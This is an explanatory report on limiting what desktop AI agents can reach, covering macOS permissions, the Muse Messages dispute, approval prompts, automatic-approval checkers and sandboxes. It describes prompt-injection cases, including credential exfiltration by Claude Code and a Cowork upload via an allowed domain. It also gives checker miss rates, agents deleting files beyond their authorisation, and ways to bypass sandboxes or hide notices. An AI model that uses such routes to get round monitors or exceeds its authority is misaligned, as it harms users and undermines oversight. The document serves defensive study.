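Huang and colleagues measured the gap between what a desktop agent can reach and what its tasks use. They tracked files and system calls on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software. System calls are the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. The researchers compared the files and system calls available on an ordinary machine with those used by Agent S3, a research agent, and by a person doing the same tasks.

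The machine offered more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. On tasks such as browsing and coding, the agent and the person each used about a quarter of the system calls. They used orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. If that means two orders, a task touched roughly a thousand files.

Huang and colleagues conclude that giving agents access to the whole system is unnecessary and risky. Their figures are good evidence that it is unnecessary, at least for benchmark tasks, but weaker evidence that it is risky, because they count every file equally. One file containing a server key can matter more than ten thousand font files. Similarly, cutting the system calls to a quarter would not reduce risk much if the remaining quarter included those that open, change and delete files, as it would for almost any useful task.

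The person's small footprint also suggests that the excess comes from the ambient authority of user accounts, not from how agents work. These footprints come from watching tasks that have already run, so they can't show exactly what the next task will need. The designer could still look at what her agent opened over a month and withdraw its access to everything else. She would struggle to do this on a Mac because, as Tsai points out, users can't see what an app with Full Disk Access has done. This is partly why an argument over Muse in the autumn of 2026 was hard to settle.

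### The dispute over Muse and Apple Messages

In late September, *Inc.* columnist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had accessed and uploaded his Messages database without permission (Heer, 2026, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*). Aten said he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" but later found it turned on in Muse's settings.

Andy Stone of Meta replied that Muse can read Messages only if the user has both granted Full Disk Access in macOS and turned on the Messages connector in Muse.

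The developer Jeff Johnson found Aten's description confusing and tried to reproduce the events. He installed Muse in a virtual machine and recorded its first run. In a passage that Tsai quotes, Johnson explains that a macOS app cannot grant itself Full Disk Access or request it through a standard prompt. The app can only open the right page of System Settings, where the user has to grant the permission by hand. Johnson concluded that if Muse did upload the database, the only plausible explanation was that Aten had granted it Full Disk Access at some point.

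Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, reached much the same view with a different test. He added code to his own Mac app, Micro.blog, which like Muse runs outside Apple's sandbox, to try to open the Messages database. macOS blocked it. He then tried to read the database by controlling Terminal, an app that already had permission, as a devious agent might. macOS displayed a prompt asking whether to allow this, and Reece thinks Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

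These tests make it very likely that Muse had Full Disk Access on Aten's Mac. Otherwise Muse would have needed an unknown flaw in macOS, and nobody has produced evidence of one. Tsai suspects that Muse requested the permission and that Aten either forgot granting it or didn't understand what it did. This is easy to believe because macOS leaves each app to provide its own instructions for turning on Full Disk Access, so users mostly read an explanation written by the developer who wants the permission.

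The tests provide much less evidence about the connector. Johnson and Reece showed what macOS does when an app lacks Full Disk Access, but that cannot establish whether Aten declined the connector or how it came to be on. He may have misremembered or misread a setup screen, or a fault in Muse may have turned the connector on.

A second column by Aten added to the confusion. Heer reads it as suggesting that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards, though Aten never says so outright. Heer notes that this could point to a security problem in macOS. But if Muse had already uploaded the database, as Aten claimed, it could have kept answering questions from the copy, because withdrawing a permission stops an agent from reading more data but does not delete what it has already copied.

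Muse first attributed its knowledge to Aten's notifications, an explanation Reece considers a hallucination. The later reports about Signal make it slightly more plausible, since Muse could evidently get the contents of a message without opening any database. But Aten's claim was about the database, and the tests suggest that Muse reached it through Full Disk Access. An agent's description of what it can reach is text generated by a model, so an inventory should not rely on it.

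Patrick Wardle, who found the security flaw in Muse, pointed out that Full Disk Access alone makes such files readable. Meta's two conditions, Full Disk Access and an enabled connector, may accurately describe how Muse is meant to work, but macOS enforces only the first. Once the user grants Full Disk Access, macOS will let Muse open the Messages database whether the connector is on or off. The connector is a switch inside Meta's app, so it limits access only as long as Meta's own code enforces it.

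The switch probably works as intended nearly all the time, and Meta has an obvious interest in making it reliable. But it can fail in ways the macOS permission can't. A bug could make the app ignore it, an update could reset it, and an attacker who took over the app could bypass it. In October, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. Apple can make the first condition harder to meet by accident, but it doesn't control the second.

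If the designer declines the Messages connector but leaves Full Disk Access on, her texts stay on the list. To take them off, she has to turn off Full Disk Access in System Settings, check that the app that launches the agent doesn't have that permission either, and stop the agent from reading Messages on the screen. She also has to ask the developer to delete any copies it already holds.

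## Checking the permissions the operating system enforces

macOS itself enforces Full Disk Access, so turning that permission off protects the designer's texts better than a switch inside the agent does. But the permission has been all or nothing. Apple spent the last months of 2026 changing this in test versions of macOS 27.3.

### How macOS decides what an app may read

According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), macOS adds several checks to user accounts' file permissions, and these checks can only narrow access further. System Integrity Protection, for example, protects system folders even from root, the account with the most privileges. The App Sandbox limits each app that runs in it to certain files, but the main agents for Mac don't run in it.

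The check that matters most for agents is privacy protection, which Apple calls Transparency, Consent and Control, or TCC. Apple lists Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes among the places it treats as private. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), a series of articles based on tests with a small purpose-built app, adds removable drives, other companies' cloud storage and Time Machine backups. The series found no complete official list.

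When an app tries to list or read the contents of a private folder, macOS holds the request and refers it to TCC. The Eclectic Light Company found that TCC first checks for Full Disk Access, and if the app has it, the request goes through. Otherwise, TCC checks for permission for that particular folder, and if the user has never decided whether to grant it, macOS prompts them.

Users can also give an app access to a file without a permission prompt, by picking the file in the Open dialog, dragging it onto the app or double-clicking it. A separate macOS program runs the dialog, so the app receives only the file the user picked. Like the *cat* command, this works for a request such as "summarise this contract", but not if the agent has to find the contract first.

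TCC's folder checks protect files from being read better than from being changed. In tests on macOS 26.4, The Eclectic Light Company found that an app with no permission for Documents, Downloads or Desktop could still save files there, subject only to ordinary account permissions. An agent the designer has denied access to Documents can't read her contracts, but it can add files to the folder and might be able to overwrite one whose name it knows. The Eclectic Light Company reports that removable and network drives required consent for saving as well as reading.

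Controlling other apps requires a different permission. In macOS 27.2 it was a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access". *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reproduces Apple's description of what the switch allows, including sending email, recording the screen, monitoring the keyboard and controlling any app. A user who wanted an agent to fill in a spreadsheet had to allow all of these actions.

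macOS 27, also known as Golden Gate, had already closed a serious gap. An app with Full Disk Access could previously edit the database in which TCC records the user's decisions, and so change its own permissions. Apple moved the user's database to a protected location, according to a developer quoted by Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. The same release shielded the data folders of some hand-picked apps. Firefox's folder became unreadable from Terminal, while that of MacPass, a password manager, stayed wide open. Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, found that macOS now simply refuses some requests for another developer's app data, where it used to ask the user. Some Mac users dislike this. One of Tsai's readers complained that Firefox keeps files in its folder that people are supposed to edit by hand, and that there is no way to opt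 out.

### Apple's changes from October to December 2026

On October 2, 2026, shortly after the dispute over Muse and Messages, Apple told developers that it would tighten Full Disk Access. In the notice, which Gruber reproduces, Apple argued that some developers were using the permission to expose everything on a Mac without users' full understanding. It added that access to communication apps also compromised the privacy of the people users were talking to, and that the risks would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. Apple promised that granting such access would take "very explicit user action".

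Apple named no company, but Gruber had no doubt it meant Muse and similar agents. He worried that Apple would lock the Mac down too far, since several of his own apps need the permission. But he thought most of the roughly 150 million Mac users had no idea what they were agreeing to. On an iPhone, a person can accept every request an app makes without exposing their email, and Gruber thought people carried that habit to the Mac, where it is dangerous.

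The details arrived on November 16 with the second test version of macOS 27.3. According to Tsai, when a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders". To grant full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", click a separate red OK button for each type of data the app could reach, turn on the permission, enter a password and confirm once more. A red stop sign then stays beside the app in the settings. Developers of backup apps can ask Apple for an entitlement, a special approval built into the app, that spares their users this procedure.

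Apple also split "Device Control and Data Access" into two permissions. Accessibility is for assistive technology such as screen readers, whose developers can also apply for an entitlement, and "System & App Protection Override" is for apps that automate tasks. Hackett reports that with the second, the user can choose which apps the agent may control, for instance Mail but not Messages. The user can also make an app request permission each time it needs access.

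A bypass remains here too. In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) quotes Apple's warning that an app with this kind of access can see every window and "capture every keystroke". macOS 27.3 makes the access more visible by permanently listing the apps that have Full Disk Access in the menu bar and showing a notice when one app is controlling another. Viticci mentions that a Terminal command can apparently turn off the notice. An agent with a shell might be able to run that command, so a missing notice is weak evidence that no app is controlling another.

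The third test version followed about two weeks later and added Private Folders. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, reported on December 4 that an app can now request access to specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. The prompt shows how many emails or messages the app could read, according to Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders*.

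Apple had not released macOS 27.3 to the public as of December 8. It gave developers a release candidate on December 7, which will become the final version if nobody finds further bugs, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) put the public release later in December. Until then, most people who install an agent on a Mac will see the old, all-or-nothing switch.

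Installing the update won't change what their agents can reach either. According to Apple's notice, quoted by Tsai, permissions granted earlier "will remain in effect", and the new choices appear only for new requests. If someone gave Muse or ChatGPT Full Disk Access in September, the agent will still have it in January. The menu-bar list should at least remind them of this. To use the new controls, they would have to withdraw the permission and grant access again, folder by folder.

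### What the finer permissions stop and what they leave open

Suppose the designer gives her agent access to Documents but not Messages, and a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to look up her latest bank code. The model may follow the instruction, and the harness may forward the request, but macOS will block access to the Messages file. Folder-level permissions also let macOS enforce the choice about Messages that Muse left to Meta's own code.

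The new settings don't cover everything on the designer's list, though.

| What she wants to protect | What she can do in macOS 27.3 | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Leave Messages out of the chosen folders and the chosen apps | Texts on the screen, if the agent can record it, and copies the developer already holds |
| Client files | Leave Documents out and hand over single files through the Open dialog | Whatever she hands over, and files she keeps outside protected folders |
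| The key to a client's server | Nothing, if the key is in an unprotected folder | The key, for any unsandboxed program running under her account |
| Bank and shop logins | Leave the browser out of the chosen apps | If she includes the browser, every site where she is logged in |
| Mail on the provider's server | Nothing | Whatever the provider allows the connector to do |

The server key is easy to overlook because nothing in the new design draws attention to it. Programs usually keep such keys in a hidden folder inside the user's home folder. That location isn't on The Eclectic Light Company's list of protected folders, though the list may be incomplete. If the folder is unprotected, an agent can read the key without Full Disk Access and without a prompt, so a person who refuses every request could still lose control of a client's server. Protecting the key with a passphrase or moving it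 to another account would be safer.

Permissions also apply to whole folders, so a user who wants help with one conversation has to grant access to every conversation in the folder. The count in the new prompt is a good idea because most people underestimate how much they have kept. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) presents the count as a measure of exposure to AI services, but it measures only volume, and a single message containing a bank code can do more harm than ten thousand trivial ones.

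Once the user grants access to a folder, TCC doesn't control where the data goes next. A mail folder already contains two parts of the lethal trifecta, private data and text written by strangers. Tsai uses a program called Little Snitch to block most of his apps from the internet, so he worries less about what they can read. That won't work for an agent whose model runs on the developer's servers.

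Tsai wants an option to let an app read files without changing them, which the November version did not offer. This would suit the designer's agent, since it can search old contracts for a hotel preference without being able to edit them. The older folder checks, as tested on macOS 26.4, did nearly the opposite, controlling reading but not saving.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security* (2026) shows that the macOS privacy settings page can list an app as blocked from a folder that the app can still read. This can happen after the user selects the folder in an Open dialog, because macOS treats the selection as permission and lifts its restriction on the folder without updating the settings page. Turning the switch off again does not restore the restriction. The user has to reset the app's privacy settings with a Terminal command and restart the Mac.

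The author thinks the flaw is awkward to exploit because the user has to choose the folder, and worries more about how long the access lasts. An agent makes the sequence more likely, because "choose a folder for me to work in" is a normal way to start a task. iCloud Drive has a related problem. The Eclectic Light Company found that once a user had consented, the access wasn't shown anywhere in the settings and could apparently continue indefinitely.

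These tests predate the redesign, so someone should repeat them on macOS 27.3. Until then, Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains where to find the list of folder permissions, which users can compare with what the agent actually does. To test a folder the agent shouldn't reach, users can save a file there containing an invented phrase, mention the phrase nowhere else, and then ask the agent for it. If the agent returns the phrase, it has read the file. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the folder is blocked, since the agent may not have searched thoroughly.

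### What developers objected to

Developers' main complaint about the November version was that an app could not tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones it had received. It could only show the user instructions for finding the right page and making the right choices. Developers had long had the same problem with Full Disk Access. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) quotes a warning to developers that they had no good way to check whether an app had this access, or to ask for it.

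Apple had also removed some shortcuts. Users could no longer drag an app's icon into the list, and apps that had tried to open protected files no longer seemed to appear there automatically. Apple advised users who were unsure which folders to pick to contact the app's developer, which puts the decision back with the party that wants the access. The developer Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubted that any app would handle every combination of choices properly, or that users would understand them.

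Private Folders answers the main complaint, which matters for safety as well as convenience. Until now, the broad permission was easier to explain. With Private Folders, an app can ask for access to mail alone in a prompt, but to grant access to everything, the user must click through a series of red buttons and enter a password. A developer who cares only about sign-ups now has a reason to ask for less. Viticci thinks the change may help companies like Meta and OpenAI if they support the new settings, because people who don't trust them with a whole Mac might trust them with a folder.

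A bug in the same release, however, pushes apps toward broader access. Many apps store data in a database made up of one main file and two companion files. Apple provides a narrow method that lets a sandboxed app with permission for the main file open its companions too. The developer Ron Elemans reported that this method fails in protected folders from the second test version through the release candidate, so affected apps have to ask for access to the whole folder. Tsai (2026), in *Related Files Access Regression in macOS 27.3*, points out that the bug broke the apps of developers who followed Apple's advice but not of those who asked for more access than they needed. Apple will presumably fix it, but the bug is a warning that least privilege depends on the narrow method working at least as well as the broad one.

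Tsai also reports that permissions on the Mac break fairly often. His customers grant his app access, but the app doesn't appear in the list or works only after they reset the permission database. In the worst cases, they have to turn off System Integrity Protection, re-enter every permission for every app, or reinstall macOS. People who have been through this may well choose the broadest setting the next time.

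### Windows and phones

Microsoft limits what each Windows agent can do by giving it a separate account. The agent runs in its own desktop session, which Microsoft calls an agent workspace, and starts with access to almost none of the user's files. An administrator has to turn the feature on.

At first, Microsoft gave these agents access to six common folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads. Since December 2025, agents have had to ask for access by default. The user can allow it permanently, decide each time or refuse, but the choice applies to all six folders together, so the control is coarser than in Apple's new design.

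A separate account for the agent is still the better starting point. Apple protects only a list of places, so any file outside them, like the designer's server key, is exposed. A separate account keeps the agent out of the user's files by default, including those nobody thought to list. However, this covers only agents built to use such an account, not one like OpenClaw that a person installs in the ordinary way.

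Phones confine apps far more tightly. Gruber explains that on iPhones and iPads, no permission lets another company's app read the user's email or encrypted messages from iMessage or WhatsApp, so the user can't be talked into granting one. Android also keeps apps apart, but it lets users share their notifications with an app, which is how Muse could read Signal messages there.

These limits mean that an independent agent on an iPhone can do much less. Gruber argues for leaving the Mac more open because some people need dangerously powerful tools and buy a Mac to get them. A phone's limits also don't apply equally to everyone, since the companies that make phones and operating systems can always give their own agents more access than they offer rivals. They can also give a partner more access, as ZTE did for ByteDance's assistant.

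### Whether platform owners favour their own agents

One objection is that Apple's changes discourage people from giving ChatGPT or Muse access to their mail and messages just when Apple has its own assistant to promote. Viticci has some sympathy with this objection, noting that the new Siri has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access but doesn't go through the same procedure or appear in the Full Disk Access list.

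The difference is partly defensible. Apple wrote the software that enforces the permissions, so a user who distrusts Apple with their files would have little reason to rely on a switch for Siri. But even if a user trusts Apple completely, a hidden instruction in a stranger's email could mislead Siri too. The third reason in Apple's notice, that the risk grows as agents become more autonomous, also applies to Apple's agent as much as to Meta's. Whatever Apple's motive, Siri belongs on the designer's list of what can reach her mail, although the Mac's settings have no switch for Siri that would remind her to include it.

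The entitlements also give Apple some power over competitors, because Apple decides which developers may skip the warnings. An assistant that competes with Siri is unlikely to qualify as backup software.

The design itself suggests good faith more than bad. Apple kept Full Disk Access for anyone willing to click through, and then gave rivals a way to ask for less, when it could have abolished the permission, as Viticci had feared, or limited it to approved apps. Gruber, Hackett and Viticci all welcomed the November changes, though they write for enthusiasts, who are the least likely to be put off by a red button. Rivals could still lose customers. But a warning that an app can read all your mail is accurate, and Apple's stated reasons would justify it even if Siri did not exist, though they don't justify leaving Siri out.

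To promote competition, the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, requires the companies it covers to give rivals free access to the operating-system features that their own services use. The companies may protect the system's integrity only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. The European Commission has applied the law to iOS, iPadOS and Windows but not to macOS, so this duty does not cover the Full Disk Access changes.

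The conflict is sharper on iPhones because the law could require Apple to create access that doesn't yet exist. In December 2024 Apple warned that if it granted all of Meta's requests under the law, Meta could read users' messages and emails on their devices. Meta replied that Apple was using privacy as an excuse for anticompetitive behaviour. The Commission's decisions on Apple in March 2025 mostly concerned connected devices such as headphones and watches. In October 2026 Gruber still described the EU as wanting to force Apple to allow access to mail and encrypted messages.

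The Commission has dealt with AI assistants more directly in the case of Google. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as its own Gemini, with a decision due within six months. Equal access could mean giving rivals the same deep access as the platform owner's assistant, or limiting that assistant to the access rivals have. The first would bring the Mac's problem to phones, where users currently can't give away their messages by accident. The second would protect users better, but the duty to share features doesn't by itself require a company to restrict its own assistant.

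## Checking approval prompts, automatic approval and sandboxes

Once macOS grants an agent access to a folder, it doesn't check whether the agent should delete a particular file there. Agent developers address this with their own approval prompts, automatic approval (usually by a second model) and sandboxes.

Most published figures come from coding agents, but the same controls are spreading to other products. ChatGPT Work uses Codex technology. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), automatic approval would become the default in most Claude apps from late October.

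### Approval prompts

At first, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this relied on the typical user being a developer, who could read a command and judge the risk. An office worker is much less equipped to judge a shell command.

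Approval prompts take up the user's time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval. That is about one prompt for every 14 actions, and the agent has to wait if the person is away.

Approval fatigue also makes prompts less effective, because people pay less attention to each one as they see more of them. Anthropic noticed this within weeks of the launch. Users approved about 93% of prompts in its earlier figures and 97% by August 2026.

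Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Even OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. An experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of carelessness. Partway through a coding session, one ordinary approval prompt was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

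Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked on a practice project, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files, but low stakes can't explain this drop. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the approval prompts.

Many users turn the prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. In the newer figures from August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

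Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had also written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, since Python programs can do so much. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, along with a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

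Anthropic interprets experienced users' behavior more favorably. They interrupt the agent in about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This can work when an agent gradually drifts off course while coding, but it doesn't help when the agent sends an email, because the email has gone by the time anyone notices.

People do seem to think about some approval requests before answering. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected the plans for being poor rather than unsafe, but they had evidently read them. This supports the suggestion that the designer approve three or four payments per trip and little else. A prompt for every command is more likely to produce what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "illusion of oversight".

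### Automatic approval

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it screens an action:

1. The harness lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. A second model receives everything else and answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
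3. If the answer is to block, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning at length, and makes the final decision.
4. A refusal goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness turns to the user.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's text.

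With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex acts freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to do anything outside it. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report about 200 times fewer stops overall than with manual approval.

A checker can block harmless actions or miss harmful ones, and making it stricter usually reduces the misses but blocks more harmless actions. Anthropic's quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower second check cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overstepping that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

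Outside researchers have reported much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Measured by | Test | Harmless or authorised actions blocked | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents | 0.4% | – |
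| Anthropic | 52 real cases of overstepping | – | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Invented cases of overstepping | – | 9.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code, ambiguous requests | 37% | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues | Codex, ambiguous requests | 10% | 93% |
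| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code, ambiguous requests | 31% | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same actions, with the user's limits spelled out | 2–3% | 8–26% |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

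Yang and colleagues' figures are higher largely because their tasks don't state what the user would allow. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of job tickets but doesn't say whose files. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own, but it tries to delete a colleague's. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the test, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

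Anthropic designed its checker to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the checker should not need an explicit rule to block such a choice. In one of Anthropic's examples, it should block an agent that is told to "cancel my job" and picks the job with the most similar name. By that standard, it should block actions based on a guess about an ambiguous request, but the checker in Claude Code let through 13 of 24 such actions. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the design.

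When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, the checkers missed far fewer unauthorised actions and blocked fewer authorised ones. The agents improved even more, attempting no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs. The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so a real user's version would be less complete, but the designer could still write "only touch messages in the Travel folder".

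Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for a lack of clear limits. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with the stronger checker. Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and the harness treats a refusal as a block.

Two faults remained even when the limits were clear. The first comes from withholding tool results from the checker. A command to cancel job 4172 doesn't show whose job it is, and only an earlier result may contain that information. With the limits stated, checkers in a common test procedure missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations when they couldn't see those results and 4% when they could. Anthropic withholds them to keep hostile text away from the checker, which makes the checker harder to attack but less accurate about what a command targets.

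The other fault was in how Codex weighs risk against permission. In one run, its checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage looked small or reversible. A user who has said "only my files" would probably expect that limit to apply even when the possible damage is small.

The expected number of harmful actions that get past a checker is N × b × m, where N is the number of actions, b is the share that are harmful and m is the share of harmful actions the checker misses. For example, if the agents in an office take 10,000 actions a week, one in 1,000 is harmful and the checker misses 17% of the harmful ones, the expected number of misses is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.17 = 1.7 a week.

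With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the checker would also block about 40 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would be justified. If the office instead relied on people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who missed 86.4% of harmful actions, it would let through 8.6 harmful actions a week. The assumed share of harmful actions may be somewhat high, since OpenAI's reviewer refused only 7 of the 10,000 actions in its sample, and some of those refusals may have been mistakes.

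The formula doesn't measure severity, since it counts a deleted draft and an emptied bank account equally. If N doubles as agents do more, and the other two quantities stay the same, the number of misses doubles too. After outside testers from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it and cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Even with that improvement, if use doubled, there would be more misses than before.

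Whether automatic approval is an improvement depends on what it replaces. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have done different work.

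Automatic approval is probably safer for the many people who click through prompts or turn them off. Anthropic itself calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each prompt, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default, so careful users now have to know to switch back.

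### Sandboxes

A sandbox on a user's computer usually limits which folders the agent's commands can use and which network addresses they can contact. Both limits apply to each command and to any program it starts. They can also save the user time. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer has to ask about actions within these limits.

The network limit matters as much as the file limit because the standard file limit mainly restricts writing. In both Claude Code's sandbox and Codex's default mode, the agent can read widely but write only in its working folder. An agent inside the sandbox could therefore probably read the key to a client's server that the designer keeps on her Mac. The network limit stops a command from sending that key to a stranger. But an agent with no network access still needs a file limit, since it could otherwise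 alter a file that another program later runs with full internet access.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt included a step to read the credentials for a cloud service and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A checker that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this.

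Network limits usually include a list of permitted addresses, and each address can let more through than it seems to. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's address was on the list, so the sandbox allowed the upload. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own credential. The same problem could arise with any permitted site where an attacker can have an account, which includes most mail and file-sharing services.

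Products differ in what their sandboxes cover and whether they are on from the start.

| Product | What the sandbox covers | On by default | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Shell commands, with the network off | Yes | Tools from MCP servers, and actions that a person or the reviewer approves |
| Claude Code | Shell commands, or the whole agent in a broader version | No, the user chooses it | File tools and connectors, in the narrower version |
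| Claude Cowork | Shell commands and code that Claude writes, in a virtual machine | Yes | File access in connected folders, web fetches and local connectors |

Anthropic says the app enforces permissions on the items outside Cowork's virtual machine, which makes these limits closer to Muse's connector switch than to a sandbox. Agents like OpenClaw have even weaker limits. In all four that Pirch and colleagues studied, an attacker who takes over the code that handles incoming text may also be able to bypass the file limits, because that code and the file limits run with the same privileges.

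*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 coding harnesses for ten security features and confirmed 205 cases in which a harness had one. In 109 of these, the user had to switch the feature on. One of the ten is automatic approval, which the researchers class as a risk, so leaving it off is the safer default. When automatic approval is excluded, the user still had to switch the feature on in 83 of 175 cases, or just under half. For closed-source products, the researchers couldn't establish the answer in 53% of cases, and a buyer would have the same difficulty.

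*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without tight restrictions. The strictest setting allowed only listed network addresses, made most of the disk read-only and removed administrator rights, which made seven of the tasks impossible. Under this setting, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Some of the extra cost came from agents that kept working until they ran out of time.

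These figures probably overstate what the designer would lose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points, about 15 of them from removing administrator rights alone. The tasks assumed such rights, but an agent rarely needs them to sort mail or book hotels.

Isolation also has less obvious drawbacks. Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside, a change it believes had minimal effect on security. Companies also complained that isolation prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs instead, but these arrive only after the fact.

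**Exceptions to the sandbox.** If a sandbox allows exceptions, its protection depends on whoever grants them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it doesn't change the sandbox's settings. This is accurate, but actions that the reviewer approves can run outside the sandbox, as 713 did in OpenAI's sample. Those actions relied for safety on the reviewer, a second model with its own error rates, rather than on the sandbox. Claude Code has a similar weakness, according to Anthropic, because a process outside its sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A tired user or a persuasive injected prompt can cause a command to run without the sandbox.

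### Whether the limits hold

Zhu and colleagues also tested the features in six harnesses. They built 23 coding tasks and planted misleading material in them, such as a maintenance guide that presents a harmful step as routine. They ran each task ten times per setting with the same model, GLM-5.2, and counted how many of the attacker's aims and the user's requirements the agent fulfilled.

| Limit | Attack success, off → on | User's requirements met, off → on |
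|---|---|---|
| No network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limit on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Limits on connectors | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |

Cutting off the network stopped nearly every attack in its tests, which supports treating it as an essential part of a sandbox. Almost all the useful work lost needed the network, while checks on local code gave the same results. Allowing a short list of addresses might recover much of that work, but it would carry the risk that Cowork's flaw exposed. Each limit was tested on its own tasks, so the results in the table aren't directly comparable. A list of forbidden commands did well in these tests, but it can stop only the commands that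 someone thought to include.

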